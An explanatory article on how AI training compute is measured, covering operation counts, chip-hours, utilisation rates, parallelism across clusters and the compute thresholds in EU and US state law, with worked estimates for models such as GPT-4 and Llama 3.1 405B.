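# How computing power is measured when AI training runs across many chips, clusters and data centres

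## Operations, AI chips and clusters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models, because models trained with more compute generally perform better, and lawmakers have begun to use it to decide which models need closer oversight. A large model trains on thousands of chips at once for weeks or months, and the chips spend part of that time moving data instead of calculating. The speed of a single chip therefore gives little idea of the total. Analysts mainly calculate the total from either the number of operations the model's design requires or the length of time the chips ran. The amount of hardware a company or country has installed limits what it can train.

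### What counts as one operation

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The common 32-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, according to *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, an article in the engineering newsletter Construction Physics. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

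Training consists overwhelmingly of multiplications and additions, because a neural network is essentially a long series of matrix products. To get one entry of a matrix product, a chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. Because an addition regularly follows each multiplication, chips do both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which by convention still counts as two operations. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mnk FLOP, because the result has m × n entries and each needs k multiply-adds. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion FLOP.

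A multiply-add is usually counted as two operations. *Counting flops*, a unit of a UT Austin programming course, attributes this to marketing, since counting it as one would halve every advertised speed. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, counts two because chip makers usually do so in their speed figures, and an estimate that divides operations by speed has to count both the same way. Some profilers, the programs that tally a model's operations, count one. If two estimates for the same model differ by almost exactly a factor of two, the way they count multiply-adds is the first thing to check.

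FLOP measures an amount of computation, in operations, and FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. "FLOPS" with a capital S normally means the speed, but SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has used it for the total computation used to train GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The petaflop/s-day is an amount of computation, much as the kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs one petaflop/s-day of computation in a day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 10^20.

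OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Construction Physics estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 243,000 petaflop/s-days, almost 10,000 times the 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP it gives for the earlier GPT-2. SemiAnalysis estimates 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Both GPT-4 estimates may come from the same unofficial reports, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate.

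### From chip to campus

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing very many of these operations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. It estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

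Analysts now use NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, as the benchmark for other chips. Its main version contains 528 Tensor Cores, circuits built to multiply matrices and add up the results (NVIDIA, 2022). NVIDIA's product page lists a speed of 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk for "sparsity". The chip reaches that speed only if at least two of every four values in a matrix are zero, so that it can skip them. Training can hardly ever use sparsity, according to Construction Physics. Without it, the chip's theoretical peak is half as high, about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and this is the relevant figure for training.

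Servers usually hold four or eight H100 chips each. Inside the server, NVIDIA's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second to and from each chip, about seven times as much as PCIe, the standard connection inside computers. Newer systems extend NVLink across a whole rack. NVLink connects the 72 chips in a GB200 rack so closely that *Networking*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for the system, describes them as acting as a single chip.

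The links between racks differ from those within a rack. A cluster is a set of chips on a fast network that lets them work on one training run. In NVIDIA's design, InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, connects the racks, while ordinary Ethernet handles storage and management. Some companies use a version of Ethernet for the main network too. Data travelling between racks passes through layers of switches. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists 130 switches for the main network of a 1,152-chip cluster and 1,040 for that of a 9,216-chip cluster, or about one switch for every nine chips at either size. The larger cluster fills 128 racks, and NVIDIA says the design can grow further.

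The campus is the next level up from the cluster and is defined more loosely. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share an owner or operator, and run specialised AI hardware. The definition does not require a network to connect the buildings, so a campus may hold one cluster or several.

| Level | Typical size | What links the parts |
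| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | One H100 with 80 GB of memory | Chip to its own memory: 3,350 GB/s |
| Server | 4 or 8 chips | NVLink: 900 GB/s per chip |
| Rack (newer systems) | 72 chips | NVLink, through switches |
| Cluster | Thousands of chips or more | InfiniBand or Ethernet, through layers of switches |
| Campus | One or more buildings | Optical fibre, if the owner has linked the buildings at all |

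The industry calls links within a rack "scale-up" and links between racks "scale-out". NVIDIA has more recently used "scale-across" for links between sites.

### Why one chip is not enough

Training GPT-4 on a single H100 would take roughly 1,700 years. In practice a training run gets only part of a chip's peak speed, and 40% is a reasonable assumption, which gives an H100 about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, the 2.1 × 10^25 operations in GPT-4's training would take 5.3 × 10^10 seconds. With 25,000 H100s at the same 40%, they would take about 25 days.

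SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. Those chips had a combined peak of 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, compared with about 99 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

A large model also does not fit into one chip's memory. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. With a common training method, each parameter takes up 10 bytes: 2 for the parameter itself and 8 for running averages used to adjust it. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google researchers, gives this figure and concludes that a Google chip with 96 GB of memory can hold at most about 9 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, an H100 can hold 8 billion. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 700 GB, so it would need nine H100s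 even without the intermediate results of the calculation, which often take up more memory than the parameters do.

The chips have to work together, which takes more than a large number of them. Construction Physics calculates that a data centre with 100,000 H100s has the raw arithmetic speed of 5 to 10 million iPhones, but adds that wiring iPhones together would not come close to matching its performance. The phones lack the memory speed and the links needed.

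### How the work is split

Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the model processes a batch of examples. For a language model, a batch contains a few million tokens (words or pieces of words). The forward pass computes the model's predictions. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. Each parameter is then adjusted slightly in that direction. Engineers can divide this work among chips in several ways.

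In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, so the chips compute different gradients. Before updating the parameters, they combine these gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives every chip the same result and keeps the copies identical. The forward pass needs no communication, and a chip can send the gradient for one layer while computing the next gradient.

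Memory limits this method because each chip must hold everything. Engineers get round this with fully-sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the other slices, layer by layer, just before it needs them. Communication is a second limit and is harder to avoid. Adding chips shrinks each chip's share of the batch but not the size of the gradient, so at some point exchanging gradients takes longer than the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model shows that this happens when the number of tokens per chip falls below the chip's speed divided by the speed of its link. For Google's TPU v5p, using its links along one axis of the network grid, the threshold is 4.6 × 10^14 divided by 1.8 × 10^11, or about 2,550 tokens. A bigger batch would keep more chips busy, but very big batches bring diminishing returns in what the model learns.

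Tensor parallelism divides each layer across several chips. A layer is mostly one or two large matrices, and each chip multiplies its inputs by its slice of them to produce part of the layer's output. The chips must combine these parts before the calculation can continue. This exchange is hard to overlap with other work, unlike the exchange of gradients, because the next multiplication needs its result. Engineers therefore generally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or a rack, where NVLink is available.

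Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and puts different layers on different chips. The first group of chips might hold layers 1 to 5 and the next group layers 6 to 10, with each group passing its output to the next. Very little data has to move between groups, so slower links are enough. But the last group sits idle until the earlier groups have finished. Engineers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another, as on an assembly line.

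Large runs combine all of these. As an illustration, take 1,024 servers with eight chips each. Tensor parallelism could split every layer over the eight chips of a server, and pipeline parallelism could spread the layers over 16 servers, so that 128 chips hold one copy of the model. The 8,192 chips then hold 64 copies, which share the batch by data parallelism. (Models that consist of many specialised sub-networks allow a further split, expert parallelism, with the sub-networks on different chips.)

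Splitting a training run across chips has almost no effect on how many operations the training mathematically requires, but it greatly affects how long the chips take and how much of that time they spend waiting for data. Operation counts and chip time can therefore give different impressions of the same run.

### Three questions about computing power

Researchers compare models by the number of operations used to train them, because this count does not depend on which chips did the work or how well the engineers used them. It covers the final version of the model and normally leaves out earlier experiments. Regulators use the count too. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP faces extra duties, and Epoch AI keeps a list of the models it believes exceed that threshold. The estimates above put GPT-4 at twice the threshold.

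Chip-hours measure training by the number of chips used multiplied by the hours they ran. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so whoever pays for the training needs this figure. Outsiders also use it when a developer keeps a model's design secret, because a cluster is harder to hide. When Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, it started from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, because it had better evidence for these numbers than for the total number of operations. These ranges give between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours. Chip-hours don't account for the quality of the chip, and an H100 can perform far more operations in a day than a chip from ten years earlier.

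The amount of hardware that exists indicates what a company or a country could do. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and other open sources, for an audience of the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. It estimated that roughly 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been delivered worldwide by late 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it. Which data centre ranks as largest can depend on the unit. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946. In the same month, a summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

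Installed capacity is also a poor guide to the computing power used in any one training run, since the owner of a site can divide it among many jobs and customers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Microsoft could instead use the same chips to train one much larger model, run experiments, or answer users' questions.

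## Counting the operations a training run performs

The number of operations it takes to train a language model depends mostly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes. Neither number depends on the chips, so researchers can compare a model from 2020 with one from 2026 without knowing much about the hardware used to train them.

The operation count depends on both a model's size and the amount of data it processes, so a smaller model can take more computation to train than a larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which tell companies how to estimate training compute under the AI Act, contain several worked examples. One unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters processed 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with 600 million parameters took more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP,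 because it processed 36 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information about a model. The alternative, estimating from chip time, requires assuming what share of their peak speed the chips reached. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of models, gives a typical share of 30% to 50% for large training runs. Assuming 50% when the true share was 30% would make the estimate two-thirds too high.

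### Six operations per parameter per token

A typical layer turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, with one parameter for each pair of input and output. For every token, each parameter is used in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4.2 million parameters and takes 8.4 million FLOP per token. A model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token in the forward pass.

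The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the chip computes two gradients for each layer. It uses the gradient for the layer's parameters to adjust them, and the gradient for the layer's inputs to compute the gradients of the previous layer, which produced those inputs. Each calculation is a matrix product about as large as the one in the forward pass, so each takes 2N operations and the backward pass takes 4N.

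Together the two passes take 6N FLOP per token. For D tokens, training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

D includes repeats. One of the Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion.

The formula leaves out some small items. Between layers, the chip applies simple functions to the outputs, which takes a few operations per output, a trivial number compared with the thousands of multiplications needed to produce each one. Adjusting the parameters takes a few operations per parameter, but only once per batch of perhaps millions of tokens. Epoch AI points out that convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same parameter at many positions in an image. Counting parameters therefore understates the operations in these networks, and the number of connections is a better starting point. Counting parameters can also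 overstate the operations in a language model, because the table of word embeddings, where the model looks up the numbers for each token, can hold many parameters, but a lookup takes no arithmetic.

The formula gives the same count when a run is split across chips. In the earlier example, 8,192 chips held 64 copies of a model, with each copy spread over 128 chips. Each chip holds about N/128 parameters and uses them on D/64 tokens, so it performs 6 × N/128 × D/64 operations. Multiplying by 8,192 gives 6ND again. Combining the gradients adds roughly one addition per parameter for each copy in each step. This is only a little arithmetic compared with the rest of the step, in which each copy processes thousands of tokens and performs six operations per parameter for each one.

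### Long passages and mixture-of-experts models

The 6ND formula covers only arithmetic that involves parameters. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which also use attention to combine information from different tokens in the same passage. For each token, the chip compares it with the others and takes a weighted average of their information. This involves multiplying the tokens' values with one another, so the work grows with the length of the passage and is not reflected in the parameter count.

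Suppose a model represents each token by d numbers (its width) and reads passages of L tokens. By the layer formulas in Epoch AI's notes, attention normally adds about 4Ld FLOP per token to each layer's forward pass, or 12Ld with the backward pass. A model that predicts the next token can draw only on earlier ones, which on average halves the necessary work to 6Ld. With n layers, the fuller formula is:

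C ≈ (6N + 6nLd) × D

A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, which account for 72d² FLOP per token. For passages of L tokens, attention increases this total by a fraction of about L/(12d). At a width of 16,000, that adds about 4% for passages of 8,000 tokens and 67% for passages of 128,000 tokens. The simple formula is therefore accurate enough for short passages but clearly too low for very long ones.

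The Commission accepts 6ND for "large" transformers, which a footnote defines as those whose number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the passage length. Under this definition, a model with 1 billion parameters would qualify even if it read passages of a billion tokens. The footnote probably should refer to the model's width instead, because attention is negligible only when the width is well above one-twelfth of the passage length.

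Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction because they send each token through only a few of their many specialised sub-networks, known as experts. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses. For a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the correct count is 6 × 40 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is 15 times too high and well over the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

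### The count for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good example because outsiders know both of the numbers they need. It is a dense model, meaning that every token uses all of its 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI calculates the same figure, also from the parameter count and the amount of data. This is 1.8 times its estimate for GPT-4. The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 5% error in the number of tokens would change the result by 5%. Meta also reported how many GPU-hours the training took, so the figure can be checked separately against chip use.

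### When developers withhold the details

Most leading developers no longer publish their models' parameter counts and the amount of data used in training. Epoch AI's list of models above the EU threshold had 33 entries by mid-2025, but Epoch AI could estimate training compute from these figures for only seven, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

For several closed models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve to the scores of models with known training compute and used the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score. It then took the median estimate across all benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One such test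 gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, although the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it.

Estimating training compute from test scores does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. They perform a lot of extra computation while answering, so their scores do not reflect training compute in the same way. Epoch AI lists both without a compute figure. Estimates from test scores are also useless for studying how compute affects those scores, and Epoch AI advises researchers to remove them from such analyses.

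Epoch AI's confidence labels show roughly how precisely outsiders can estimate the number of operations in a training run. Its best label, "confident", means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three. "Speculative" allows a factor of about 31 in either direction, and Epoch AI's notes cite GPT-4 as an example. An estimate's accuracy depends on its inputs, and outsiders have to guess at least one of them for most of the largest models.

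### What belongs to the run

Developers know the figures for their own training runs, but they still have to decide which operations to count. The 6ND formula gives the number of operations needed to train one model on one body of data. Developers now do much else to make a finished product, and there is no single convention for which of that work to include. Epoch AI includes the original training of any model that the developer built on, and records fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses, in a separate column.

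The Commission has the most detailed rules. For models that may exceed the 10^25 threshold, its general principle is that companies should count all computation that contributes to the models' capabilities. It adds that its list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

| Computation | Does the Commission count it? |
| --- | --- |
| Original training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the parameters | Yes |
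| Generating training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
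| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |

Recomputation is the simplest case. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations. To save memory, engineers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of one-third, but does not change the resulting model. How much a developer recomputes depends on how much memory its chips have, so counting these operations would make the total depend on the hardware.

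Reinforcement learning matters more, because it can add a lot of computation that 6ND misses. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, while learning from it takes six. Suppose the model generates ten attempts of equal length for each one it learns from. The attempts then cost 20 operations for every six spent on learning, so a count of the learning alone would miss about three-quarters of the total. (Developers can generate the attempts on a separate cluster, which affects the network traffic but not the count.)

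The Commission does not explicitly mention unsuccessful attempts in reinforcement learning, but it does address a very similar case. If a company generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts, because the company needed all of them to find the ten. That reasoning and the general principle should both apply to unsuccessful attempts, but a company that wanted a lower total could point to the lack of an explicit rule.

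Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger parent model, leaves a larger gap. If a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the parent and 5 × 10^24 on the small model, the small model stays below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from the parent's training. The computation spent generating the parent's text for the small model's training presumably does count, as synthetic data, provided that the text isn't public. One argument for excluding the parent's own training is that the parent exceeds the threshold in its own right if the company also offers it in the EU. The exclusion most benefits a company that keeps the parent to itself and sells only the small model.

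Abandoned runs probably fall outside the count too. The Commission excludes computation that contributed to a model only through what people learned from it. A company that stops a run after 10^25 FLOP and starts again from scratch can apparently leave out the first run, but it must include that run if it reuses the parameters. Total training compute under these rules can therefore be far below the compute the company used to develop the model.

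### Thresholds in law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The provider can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The Commission takes training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can also generate language or turn text into images or video.

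Companies have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 threshold. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they have to plan and reserve computing capacity in advance. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep track of the total during training and afterwards. A notification has to state the amount to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it.

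The Commission describes two ways to estimate the amount:

- **From the model's architecture.** The company multiplies the number of operations in one forward and backward pass by the number of passes. For some large dense transformers it can use 6ND.
- **From the hardware.** The company multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached.

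Companies may use another method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They have to document their assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The 30% margin matters near the threshold, because a company could report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and be within the margin even if the true total is 1.04 × 10^25. The margin is still far narrower than the factor of three Epoch AI allows for its best estimates, because a company can look up figures that outsiders have to infer.

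These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Amendments made to the Act a few days earlier did not suspend or delay the duties for these models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

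Several governments and experts consider the threshold of 10^25 operations too low. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on domestic companies. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, when observers expected dozens more models to pass the threshold within months.

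Two American states use a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations matters because some chips can also calculate with whole numbers, and a count of floating-point operations alone would leave that work out. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold after its release.

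New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition instead. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

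The higher threshold covers far fewer models. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the European threshold but at only 38% of the American one. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, only two of the 33 models have an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. That number will have grown since. The California Department of Technology will review the state's definition each year and recommend whether to update it, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

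## Counting chip time and multiplying by a utilisation rate

Outsiders often know more about a developer's chips than about its models, because a large cluster is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 from the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Epoch AI's evidence for the size of GPT-4.5's training cluster included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

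The estimate depends only on the product of the number of chips and the length of the run, measured in chip-hours, which is sometimes easier to find than either number. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) often could not determine how long a run had lasted but could more often estimate its chip-hours. Compute can also be estimated from spending, as Epoch AI did for Mistral Large, a French model, using its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud company. However, a budget can also cover experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues assume that, with these included, developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final training run.

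### From chip-hours to operations

Chip time becomes an amount of computation in two steps. Multiplying it by the chip's peak speed gives the most operations the chips could have performed, and multiplying that by the utilisation rate allows for the speed they really reached:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020, is Epoch AI's worked example. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an NVIDIA chip two generations older than the H100, with a 16-bit peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At a utilisation of 30%, the total is:

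2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the type of chip and the chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the number format, which determines the peak speed, and the utilisation.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four factors for outsiders to find out. An older guide from Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other neural networks. The figures Epoch collected from real training runs range from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Even a single chip, which has no delays from communicating with other chips, is very unlikely to exceed 75%.

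### Two kinds of utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a cluster's peak performance spent on operations that the training mathematically requires. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations required per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak performance.

When Meta trained LLaMA 65B, released in 2023, each A100 chip processed about 380 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × 65 × 10^9 × 380, or 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The A100's 16-bit peak is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is about 47.5%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46% for the same run because it also counts attention operations that the six-per-parameter estimate leaves out.

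Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including those that recompute activations, so it is at least as high as MFU. Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM made MFU popular, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, and *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2% for the run. The chips thus performed about 25% more operations than the training required, equivalent to repeating about three-quarters of the forward pass.

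A chip-time estimate should use MFU to be comparable with 6ND. Using hardware utilisation instead would make the estimate for PaLM a quarter too high. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays is even less suitable. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that it can stay high when moving data to and from memory slows the chips and MFU drops.

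A utilisation rate must also be multiplied by the same peak speed that was used to calculate it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average speed of 558 × 10^12 FLOP/s per H100. That is 56% of NVIDIA's stated 16-bit peak, but 70% of 794.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication an H100 can achieve in practice. Multiplying the stated peak by 70% would overstate the computation by a quarter.

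### Rates reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent utilisation rates span a wider range than the 30% to 50% usually assumed. The lowest are in *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes further training of two small models on Turkish text, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI company Reflection. Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on GB300s, newer NVIDIA chips with 2.3 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports much higher rates for a dense model.

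| Training | Chips | Reported MFU (16-bit peak) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Ignorance, 2025 | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark, 2025 | 576 to 2,304 H100s | About 54% |
| Mecellem, 1.7 billion parameters, 2026 | H100s | 20% to 21% |
| Mecellem, 4 billion parameters, 2026 | H100s | 19% |
| Beam, main training, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% when running steadily, 18% on average |
| Beam, later training on longer passages, 2026 | GB300s | 8% to 14% |

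Some of these differences come from how operations are counted. Reflection leaves attention out of its count. This hardly affects the reported MFU for the main training, where attention made up about 2% of the operations, but it lowers the reported MFU for very long passages.

Benchmarks tend to give higher rates than full training runs because they can be too short to include many failures. An example log in NVIDIA's documentation covers 50 training steps in about 16 minutes. Software updates can also raise the rate. Patel and Nishball found that they raised the MFU for a GPT-3-sized model from 34% to 54% during 2024, on a cluster of 128 H100s throughout. An analyst who borrows a rate from a similar model therefore needs a rate from about the same time.

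Reflection published enough about Beam to compare the two ways of estimating training compute. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training. At peak speed, the 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the 21.9 days they were in use. Multiplying that by the steady MFU of 21% gives 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 64% higher than the 6ND estimate.

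Most of the difference comes from interruptions. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection kept. The rest went to restarts, work lost since the last saved copy, and other uses of the cluster, which took 1.7 days. Training had to recover from failures 103 times, and typically took 34 minutes after a restart to return to 90% of normal MFU. These slow periods pull the average MFU down to 18%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an overall rate of about 14% and a total of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 9% of the operation count.

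An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates might have assumed 40% utilisation and estimated 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times too high and just over the European Union's threshold. Someone who counted racks could also have got the number of chips wrong, because Reflection assigns 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to a training job and keeps the others as spares that run less important work. At that rate, 6,144 chips would occupy 96 racks containing 6,912 chips.

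Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate this way, because chips that generate text often have much lower utilisation than chips that train a model. SemiAnalysis calculated that eight H100s generating 20 tokens per second with a dense trillion-parameter model would have a utilisation below 5%, though chips that serve many requests at once can achieve higher utilisation. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as the main training took. About four-fifths of the chips were generating attempts, so applying the main training's MFU to all of those hours could overstate the computation considerably.

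### Checking the count for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to its model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. On 16,384 chips, that would be about 78 days. At full 16-bit peak speed, the chips would have performed:

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The operation count was 3.8 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports higher MFUs of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% for training on passages of 131,072 tokens. At 41%, the training should have taken about 26 million hours, almost 5 million fewer than Meta reported.

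Downtime probably explains part of the gap. During one 54-day period, training stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unplanned. Meta says useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the MFU covers only time spent training but the chip-hours include downtime, 10% downtime would reduce effective utilisation from 41% to 37%.

Another likely cause is attention, which 6ND leaves out. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP to train this model on a passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than six operations per parameter per token. If Meta counted the same way, the comparable total would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilisation 38%. NVIDIA's figure is close to the count for comparing every token with all the others in the passage. Counting only comparisons with earlier tokens would add 4% instead of 9% and imply a utilisation of 36%. Downtime and attention could therefore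 explain the whole gap, but Meta does not say exactly how it measured MFU or chip-hours.

Several smaller effects may also have contributed:

- **Smaller batches.** Meta used batches of at most 8 million tokens for the first 2.87 trillion tokens and 16 million after that. All its published MFU figures are for the larger size, and smaller batches can leave each chip with less work between exchanges of data.
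- **Long passages.** Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens while gradually lengthening the passages, which lowered the MFU and added attention work that 6ND leaves out.
- **Fine-tuning.** The chip-hours may include training after the main run, which the count of 15.6 trillion tokens does not cover.

Recomputation is not a likely cause, because Meta had enough memory to avoid it for passages of 8,192 tokens.

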